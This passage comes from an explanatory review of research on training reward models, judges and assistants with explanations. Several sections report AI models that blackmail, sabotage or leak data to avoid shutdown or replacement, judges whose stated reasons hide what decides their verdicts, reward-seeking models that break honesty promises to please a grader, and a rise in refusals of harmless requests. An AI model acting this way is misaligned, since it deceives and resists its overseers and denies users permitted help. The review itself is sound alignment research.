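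The references are less reliable than those of Wang and colleagues. HelpSteer3 has human explanations, which Gemini 3 Pro merged into one reference per pair. For datasets with only labels, Gemini 3 Pro wrote an explanation to fit each label, and that explanation may not match the annotator's reason. Gemini 3 Pro also made the comparisons in the benchmark and had the lowest rate of wrong reasons, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3 against 11.7% for the next best model. The measure may partly reward explanations that resemble Gemini's.

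### Checking reasons without a reference

A judge can have a good reason that no annotator mentioned. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, therefore dropped reference explanations. Their method, DECERT, gives each judgment three scores between 0 and 1:

- **Soundness** is high if the claims are accurate and follow from one another. A claim can't score higher than the weakest claim it depends on.
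- **Coverage** is the share of important issues that the reasons address. A language model lists the issues beforehand, without seeing the judgment.
- **Decision support** is high if the verdict would stand even if every question left open went against it.

For code, the method gives correctness a weight of 0.40, following instructions 0.25, completeness 0.20 and clarity 0.15. Suppose the reasons show that response A is better on correctness and following instructions but don't show which response is better on the other two criteria. In the worst case, response B is better on both, so A's lead is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 and decision support is (1 + 0.30)/2 = 0.65. If the reasons show only that A is better on correctness, its worst-case lead is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 and decision support falls to 0.40.

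The overall quality is the geometric mean of the three scores, so one very low score pulls it down sharply. In one example, two judgments correctly ranked a response that gave a light beam's travel time as 6.62 hours above one that gave it as five minutes. The first identified the mistaken unit conversion and scored 0.98. The second treated five minutes as factually correct, favored the 6.62-hour response mainly for its presentation, and scored 0.49.

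Sun and colleagues sampled eight judgments for each pair of responses and used the scores to build preference data about judgments. They always ranked a judgment with the right verdict above one with the wrong verdict. When all eight verdicts were right, they paired the best-reasoned judgment with the worst-reasoned one if their scores were far enough apart. The table compares the results with those of Wang and colleagues on the same two benchmarks, which differ from the training data in both studies.

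| Study and model | RM-Bench, verdicts only | RM-Bench, with reasons | JudgeBench, verdicts only | JudgeBench, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | 83.6% | 86.7% | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-30B | 84.9% | 87.1% | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| Sun and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 63.3% | 67.0% | 39.1% | 42.6% |
| Sun and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 73.5% | 76.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

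Sun and colleagues report lower JudgeBench scores partly because they count a pair as correct only if the judge is right with the responses in both orders. Within each study, training on reasons improved every model's scores on both benchmarks. Sun and colleagues also retested the 8B version of R-Align, which scored 72.8% and 48.6%. Their verdict-only Qwen model scored about the same, though the two models had different training data.

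Some of the gain comes from the pairs of correct verdicts. Adding them to verdict-only training raised the Llama model's accuracy on RM-Bench from 46.7% to 52.9%, where a comparison counts as correct only if the model judges it correctly in both orders. When the team combined the three quality scores with an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean, accuracy was 43.0%, lower than without these pairs. Extra training data alone therefore doesn't explain the improvement.

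Coverage is the weakest part of the method. On 500 human-annotated examples, the language model that lists important issues found only 29% of the issues people had listed. Even so, the finished Llama judge also matched human reasons better. Its average precision on the test set of Wang and colleagues rose from 0.21 to 0.26, although it was trained without any human explanations.

### Explanations in direct preference optimisation

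Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It takes as the reward β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π(y) is the probability that the policy writes response y, π₀(y) is the probability under a fixed copy of its starting point, and β is a constant. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, added a term for explanations:

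L = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) − γ log π(explanation | prompt, preference).

The policy learns to prefer the chosen response and to explain why it is better. In most of the experiments, Just and colleagues told the language model which response was preferred and had it write the explanations itself before they trained it.

On one dataset, plain DPO needed about 9,000 pairs before GPT-4o preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's 60% of the time. With explanations, 3,000 pairs were enough, and the win rate later passed 66%. The policy trained with explanations also won more than 60% of direct comparisons with plain DPO.

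Some of this may reflect a preference for brevity. The average response was 364 long with explanations and 2,021 without, and GPT-4o was asked which response was more "helpful, harmless, and concise". Many of the explanations also described conciseness as a strength. But brevity is unlikely to explain all of it, since win rates also rose on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate benchmark, after a correction for length. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the gains over plain DPO were small, at 0.8 and 1.6 points for the two training datasets.

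Just and colleagues also trained policies on bad explanations and compared them with a policy trained on the correct ones. The policy trained on explanations from other examples won less than 1% of comparisons, and the policy trained on explanations with the opposite meaning won 10%. Plain DPO won much more often than either against the same kind of opponent, so bad explanations were probably worse than none. Shuffled explanations had also hurt performance in natural language inference.

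### Editing the responses instead

Developers can also teach a reward model what matters by changing the data, as Kaushik and colleagues did with rewritten film reviews. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) defines the goal as

r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all z and z′,

where T(z) is the prompt and response as they would have been if a feature such as length had had the value z. The reward should stay the same when only that feature changes.

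*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a way to reduce biases that the developer can name. A program labels the chosen and rejected responses for a bias such as jargon, and the developer adds new examples that train the reward model to disfavour it. This substantially reduced all five biases tested, jargon and vagueness most of all.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that is meant to also work on biases nobody has named. A language model identifies what should determine quality, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites a response to make it better or worse in one of these respects, changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

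These rewrites can introduce new shortcuts, because a clearer answer may also be longer. Crome therefore attaches an unrelated question to each of a set of response pairs and labels the pair a tie. Neither response answers the question, so differences in length or style should not matter. In the earlier example, the word counter would still give the 300-word response a 0.88 probability of being preferred. With a target of 0.5 for a tie, its cross-entropy would be 1.13, compared with 0.69 for a model that scored the two equally.

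Srivastava and colleagues report that Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. It also did better than the baselines at picking the best of N responses, and its advantage held as N grew. This is useful evidence about optimisation, because a larger N makes it more likely that an unusual response will score highly due to an error in the reward.

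Even with the tied pairs, a reward model could learn to ignore length only when a response is off-topic, and still reward length when the response is on-topic. Crome also depends on what the language model treats as quality, just as R-Align depends on its reference explanations.

### Whether the stated reason caused the verdict

A judge can learn to write the reasons people give and still decide by length, just as image classifiers could acquire more plausible attributions without a matching change in behaviour. Even without special training, judges give reasons that omit what influences their verdicts. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured responses labelled as new (2025) over those labelled as old (1950), and responses labelled as human over those labelled as written by a language model. Their written justifications never mentioned the labels. *The Judge Who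 Never Admits* (2026) measures how often swapping the labels changes the verdict and how often the labels appear in the stated reasons. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews similar findings for language models that answer questions using hidden hints.

Testing whether training on reasons fixes this would require experiments on the trained judge. Just before the judge gives its verdict, a researcher could replace its written reasons with ones that favour the other response and see whether the verdict changes. A researcher could also pad a response without changing its content. If the verdict flips, length influenced it, even if the judge's stated reasons don't mention length.

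Wang et al. and Lai et al. did neither. But when Wang et al. rewarded reasons alone, the model gave verdicts that contradicted them. Multiplying the reward for reasons by the verdict's correctness removes the reward when such a verdict is wrong, but doesn't require correct verdicts to come from the reasons.

Sun and colleagues came closest to testing whether a judge's reasons determine its verdict. They edited one response in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important issue, then checked whether the judge's reasons changed too. After training, the Llama judge updated its assessment in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5%, and the Qwen judge in 93.4%, up from 87.2%. The reasons therefore depend on what the responses contain. The verdict might still depend on something else, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established faithfulness. Just and colleagues altered the explanations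 used in training, which tests whether their content matters for learning. Their policy doesn't give verdicts, so the experiment doesn't test what causes a verdict.

The older research on explanations had already developed some of the missing controls, but most of these papers don't draw on it. Just and colleagues cite both the 2007 film-review study and the 2017 gradient penalty, and Srivastava and colleagues cite the rewritten film reviews. The papers on R-Align, DECERT and rationale consistency cite neither the 2007 nor the 2017 work, although Lai and colleagues say that judges should be "right for the right reasons". Neither Lai and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues trained a judge on reasons taken from other examples. Their downstream gains are good evidence that the new rewards produce better judges, but without that control they can't separate the effect of the reasons' content from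 the effect of a stricter or more finely graded reward.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) suggests a form of explanation that is easier to test. It prompts a language model to explain a reward model's preference in terms of single behaviours that a small edit could add or remove, whether or not those behaviours make the response better. If the proposed explanation is that bullet points raise the score, a researcher can delete them and see whether the score falls.

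## Teaching a language model the reasons for its conduct

Developers can also use explanations to shape a language model's own conduct. A reward model trained on reasons only has to judge responses, but an assistant has to decide what to do, sometimes in situations its developers never anticipated. Developers usually teach good conduct with demonstrations, which are example conversations where an assistant behaves well. Like a class label, a demonstration gives the right answer for one situation without the reason for it. Several principles could support the same action in that situation but different actions in others.

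In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published tests in which AI models from several companies sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute Claude's failures mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, whereas the tests gave the model tools and let it act alone. They think the model fell back on what it had learned about AIs from its pre-training text, including science fiction about badly behaved ones. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one test when the prompt gave the AI a different name.

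### Demonstrations with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time on average. They then had Claude generate thousands of similar scenarios, kept about 10,000 responses in which the assistant behaved well, and fine-tuned the model on them. The rate fell only to 15%, even though the training examples closely resembled the tests.

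For the next version, the team generated the responses with an extra instruction in the system prompt (the standing text a model receives before a conversation), then removed that instruction before training. The most effective instruction was to acknowledge uncertainty, oppose deception, and object openly to unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. The resulting responses discussed ethics and values more often, and training on them reduced misconduct to about 3%.

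| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct in the test scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good conduct with ethical reasoning | 29 million | 3% |
| The same, larger dataset | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

"Reasoning" here means the explanation a user would see. The team had switched off extended thinking, which lets the model work through a problem privately before it answers.

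Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The amount of data doesn't explain the result, since the pattern was similar when they cut the datasets to 8,000 conversations each. But the instruction that added more ethical reasoning to the better training data may also have improved the assistant's conduct. In both of the examples they print, the assistant refuses to commit sabotage. With the instruction, it lists its ethical obligations and plans to document the situation and challenge an unfair decision through proper channels. Without the instruction, it says that sabotage would compromise its integrity, but spends most of its response analysing its goals.

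### Advice about other people's dilemmas

In the advice data, the user, not the AI, faces the dilemma. The user has a reasonable goal but could reach it by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. In one randomly chosen example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defence should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure, explains why an earlier accident matters, and suggests letting the system act immediately only when its actions have little impact and are easy to reverse.

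Three million tokens of this advice did as well on the test scenarios as 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled them. The advice-trained model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment, which covers a wider range of situations. Training on test-like scenarios had made the tests a poor guide to conduct elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained partly on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. In unfamiliar situations, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. (The two released models differ in many other ways, so the experimental models are better evidence.)

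To produce the advice data, Claude wrote a dilemma based on part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have. Claude then revised the dilemma, drafted a response, and rewrote the response to fit the constitution more closely. When the team skipped the revision of the dilemma, the misconduct rate after training was 2%, within the margin of error of the full procedure's result. When they skipped the final rewrite, the rate was 19%, only slightly below the original 22%.

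So advice about dilemmas was not enough by itself. The drafts barely helped, even though they came from a model instructed to follow the constitution. But the rewrite could have improved the advice itself, its tone and its accuracy, as well as the reasons. A cleaner test would keep the rewritten advice and delete the reasons, or replace them with reasons from another dilemma, as researchers did with shuffled explanations in natural language inference. Kutasov and colleagues report neither control. Their experiment is good evidence that the quality of the responses matters a great deal, but weaker evidence that the reasons account for the improvement.

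The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. A narrator can describe a character's reasons as well as actions. In one experiment, the documents and stories together reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks designed to prevent harmful conduct. The cause is uncertain here too. Many stories showed characters handling criticism and setting boundaries, but the team acknowledges that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

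### The same demonstrations with different reasons

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) taught a model the reasons for its conduct separately from the demonstrations. They first trained it on synthetic documents about its Model Spec, which describes how its developers want it to behave and why, and then fine-tuned it on demonstrations. Developers call the first of these stages midtraining because it comes between pre-training on general text and fine-tuning.

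In their simplest experiment, Li and colleagues used demonstrations that expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. They wrote two specs that explained the same preferences differently, one by a preference for affordable things and the other by a preference for American things. They trained two copies of the language model Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about one spec, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations.

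The first copy preferred affordable options in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The fine-tuning data were identical, so the difference must have come from the documents. To test whether the cheese conversations also contributed, the team replaced them with general instruction training. The values then carried over less well to new topics. The model apparently treated the cheese preferences as examples of the value it had already learned about.

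Llama used a stated reason to choose between two values that both fitted every demonstration, whereas explanations failed to settle such a choice in Hase and Bansal's artificial number task. Llama presumably did better because it had already learned what words such as "affordable" mean.

Li and colleagues then tested the method on safety. The model acts as a company's email agent, learns that the company may replace it, and can prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations without tools. Midtraining followed by fine-tuning reduced misconduct from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning about the spec, without midtraining, left rates of 48% and 14%. Midtraining alone and fine-tuning alone both left much higher rates than the combination.

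The test differed from the fine-tuning data in form, but the spec closely covered the test's subject. It explained how fear of termination can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. The experiment therefore shows that a model can apply reasons from documents when it acts with tools, but not that the reasons would help prevent kinds of misconduct the spec never discusses.

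Optimising a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, can make that reasoning less informative about what drives the model's behaviour. Li and colleagues therefore see an advantage in midtraining, which can teach a model aligned reasoning without training its chain of thought directly. Midtraining followed by fine-tuning without any written reasoning still did better than fine-tuning with written reasoning.

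The advantage shrank as fine-tuning data increased. With midtraining, Qwen3-32B needed about a tenth as many examples with written reasoning to reach the same rate of misconduct. With the largest fine-tuning sets, of up to 80,000 examples, misconduct was close to zero with or without midtraining, so the test was too easy to show any remaining difference.

Li and colleagues also compared three specs that shared five core rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added the values behind them, and the third instead added more detailed subrules to match the second's length. The third spec controls for length, which the advice experiment did not do. Both additions reduced misconduct, so some of the benefit of explaining a rule may come from describing it more fully.

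Explanations had a clearer advantage against one failure, in which the model reinterprets a safety rule to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this failure was 20% with rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3-32B, it was 6%, 2% and 0%. Learning the purpose of a rule may make a model less likely to accept a harmful reading of it.

### When the effect fades

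OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a much weaker effect. The team trained one copy of a model the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, describing AIs that choose a good action in a fictional scenario. A second copy was trained on documents about AIs that choose a bad action, and a third skipped this stage. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

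On multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, the copy trained on the good documents scored best and the one trained on the bad documents scored worst, as expected. On chat tests, these two copies gave similar results on all but two measures. The copy trained on the good documents did better on a blackmail scenario, and the other did better on a benchmark about concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the copy without midtraining. On agentic tests, average scores did not differ significantly.

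OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped in the chat tests by making alignment a more prominent topic, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. If so, an experiment that compares documents about good conduct with no documents at all can't separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the lesson. Documents about bad conduct are a useful control because they keep the topic the same and change the lesson.

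The two studies differ in several ways that could account for their results:

| | Li and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Discussions of a spec and its reasons | Fictional scenarios in which an AI acts well or badly |
| Amount of midtraining | 41 million tokens in the scaling experiment | 340 million tokens |
| Later training | Demonstrations that follow the spec | Mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training |
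| Agentic tests | Large reduction in misconduct | No significant average difference |

OpenAI's documents also described why the AI avoided the alternative action, so a lack of reasons can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI also used at least as much text. The later training is a more likely cause. Li and colleagues got the large reduction only when demonstrations followed the documents, and OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of midtraining. OpenAI's result fits the view that documents change how a model interprets demonstrations, and have much less effect without relevant demonstrations afterward.

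But Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail with documents and stories followed only by generic chat examples, so demonstrations may not always be necessary. Their later training was much lighter than OpenAI's, which included extensive reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks that may have overridden the effect. OpenAI says it has not tried midtraining a model on knowledge of its spec. Combining the spec documents with OpenAI's later training would help separate these explanations.

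### The same conduct from different motives

Suppose a model always keeps its promises in training, and the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, rewards honesty. The model may keep promises because its developers want it to, or because the grader rewards it. Its outputs would be the same in both cases unless it learned that the grader rewarded something other than what its developers wanted.

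Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, turned this into an experiment. They call a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that it acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Starting from one model, they make two copies and fine-tune each on thousands of invented articles, memos and style guides. For one copy, the documents describe a grader that prefers one way of writing code and users who prefer another. For the other, they swap the preferences. Let R(G, D̄) be how often the first copy uses the style that its documents link to the grader, and R(Ḡ, D) how often the second copy uses that same style, which its documents link to users. The measure is

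Δ = logit R(G, D̄) − logit R(Ḡ, D), where logit p = log(p/(1 − p)).

A positive value means that the model tends to side with the grader.

The method requires the grader and users to have conflicting preferences. In an early version that described only one party's preference, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a certain coding style. The model adopted the style because it inferred that the leadership would want it too. The researchers also avoid stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise a test and choose whatever it thinks the evaluator wants. To check the method, they trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

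They then applied the method to two checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one task, the model could finish its work only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The last column shows the formula above applied to the two rates.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Δ |
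|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint was therefore much more sensitive to what it had learned about the grader. Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while its choices between other parties changed comparatively little. Training another model to cheat on coding tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

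Changing only the documents changed what the model did, which is good evidence that similar conduct can have different causes. However, Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that some unnoticed difference between the documents favoured the grader. The effect may also depend on the model. It did not replicate when vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning.

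The same ambiguity applies to models trained on reasons. If a grader prefers responses that discuss ethics, a reward-seeking model can learn to discuss ethics. Less misconduct in test scenarios is valuable whatever its cause, but it doesn't show that the stated reasons produced it.

### Which traits varied training favours

Training on more varied data can discourage a shortcut by including cases where it fails, but this may not work for reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader wants will score well in every training environment. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for why traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across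 environments, such as seeking reward.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a related measure that shows how such selection works. Let s be 1 if a response has some trait and 0 otherwise, and let ω be the factor by which an update changes the response's probability. The change in how common the trait is equals

ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

Suppose 20% of responses mention the grader, and an update makes those responses 1.5 times as likely. The share that mention it rises to 30%, an increase of 0.1, which equals the covariance, 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.2. The covariance is positive whenever a trait tends to occur in responses that training makes more likely, even if the trait did not contribute to the reward.

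To see why variety matters, suppose a developer trains a model for 10,000 updates. With ten environments, a habit that works in only one of them is reinforced by up to 1,000 updates. With 1,000 environments, it is reinforced by about ten. Working out what the grader rewards can help in every environment, so all 10,000 updates can reinforce it. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety eventually makes reward-seeking reasoning dominate. The rarer that reasoning is at the start, the more variety this takes.

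Kutasov and colleagues, however, found that misconduct in the test scenarios fell faster when they made their safety training more varied by adding descriptions of unused tools and a wider range of system prompts. These findings are compatible, because varied training favours whatever works across its environments, and that could be either concern for honesty or concern for the grader's approval. If both earn the same reward, variety can't favour one over the other.

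Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, also at OpenAI, used reinforcement learning to train traits such as truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (accepting correction from people) in realistic situations from health, science and education. OpenAI reports that the improvements extended beyond the training domains and persisted under adversarial pressure. The effects of rewarding good conduct directly can therefore generalise too. Developers should compare training on reasons with a strong version of this method, not only with simple demonstrations.

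### Training explanations and behaviour to agree

A model's stated reasons may not match its conduct, but a developer can train the model to reduce the mismatch. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) ask a model how it handles a type of request, separately give it such a request, and score how well the explanation predicts the response. They can then train the explanation to fit the behaviour, the behaviour to fit the explanation, or both. To train explanations, for example, they take the model's most likely response, sample several explanations, and reinforce those that best predict that response.

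The team first tried this with imaginary coins, each with a name and a hidden bias. The model learned to produce sequences of heads and tails for each coin, but could not reliably state the biases it was using. The team then trained it to state them, scoring each stated bias by the log probability it gave to the model's own flips. If the model produces 70 heads in 100 flips, a stated bias of 0.7 scores 70 ln 0.7 + 30 ln 0.3 = −61.1, while 0.5 scores −69.3. On ten coins left out of this training, R² between stated biases and actual flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement. A model trained on the true biases of the other 90 coins reached 0.62.

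The second task concerned refusals by Llama-3.1-8B. After Llama's explanation training, another language model used Llama's stated rules to write requests that Llama should refuse. Llama refused 92% of them, up from 36%, and still complied with 99% of the requests that its rules allowed.

Behaviour training reduced Llama's compliance with harmful requests in a standard test from 15% to 0.5%. But its refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%, and its explanations became less useful for predicting its responses. On the requests written from Llama's rules, a control in which the judge scored responses without seeing any stated rule did slightly better than behaviour training, so the stated rules may have contributed little to the improvement on these requests.

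Models can also achieve agreement by stating vague rules. In early attempts, they often gave "be safe" as the rule for every type of request, and almost any response could satisfy it. Pres and colleagues avoided this partly by asking for specific conditions and having several judges with different ethical views check each response against the rule. They also penalised unnecessary refusals, because a model that says it refuses everything and does so is perfectly consistent.

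An explanation that predicts behaviour can still be unfaithful. If a model recognises cows by the grass around them, the explanation "I look for a cow" still predicts its answers well as long as all the cows stand on grass. A stronger test is to change the input and check whether the behaviour changes as the explanation implies.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, built this test into their training. They recorded Qwen3-8B's answers to questions with and without a cue, such as a hint suggesting an answer. They then trained it to say how its answer would change without the cue, while a penalty kept its ordinary answers close to the original ones. Those answers still shifted somewhat, so some of the recorded explanations went out of date.

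The model's explanations nevertheless tended to match its new behaviour. When the recorded explanation and the current behaviour disagreed, the model described its current behaviour correctly 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty on behavioural change, its explanations matched the original model's behaviour better than its own.

Guo and colleagues also looked for a link between answers and explanations inside the network. They copied activations from one question to another and measured the effects on the answer and on the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 for a model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the model used some of the same internal information to answer the question and explain the answer, which is better evidence of faithfulness than agreement between texts.

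The model's explanations also reflected behaviour it learned later. After the team taught it answers to nonsense questions, without training it to explain them, it correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint 90.5% of the time. The training explanations didn't have to come from the same model. Explanations recorded from Llama matched Qwen's original behaviour only 53% of the time, yet a model trained on them still described itself better than it described either source. Its accuracy was 69%, compared with 88% when the explanations came from Qwen. Random errors did more damage, and the effect disappeared when more than about 30% of the training explanations were wrong at random.

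Each of these models learned to explain the effect of one kind of cue, which the researchers had chosen in advance. A developer could use the method to ask whether a hint or a user's stated role changed an answer, but would have to suspect that influence first.
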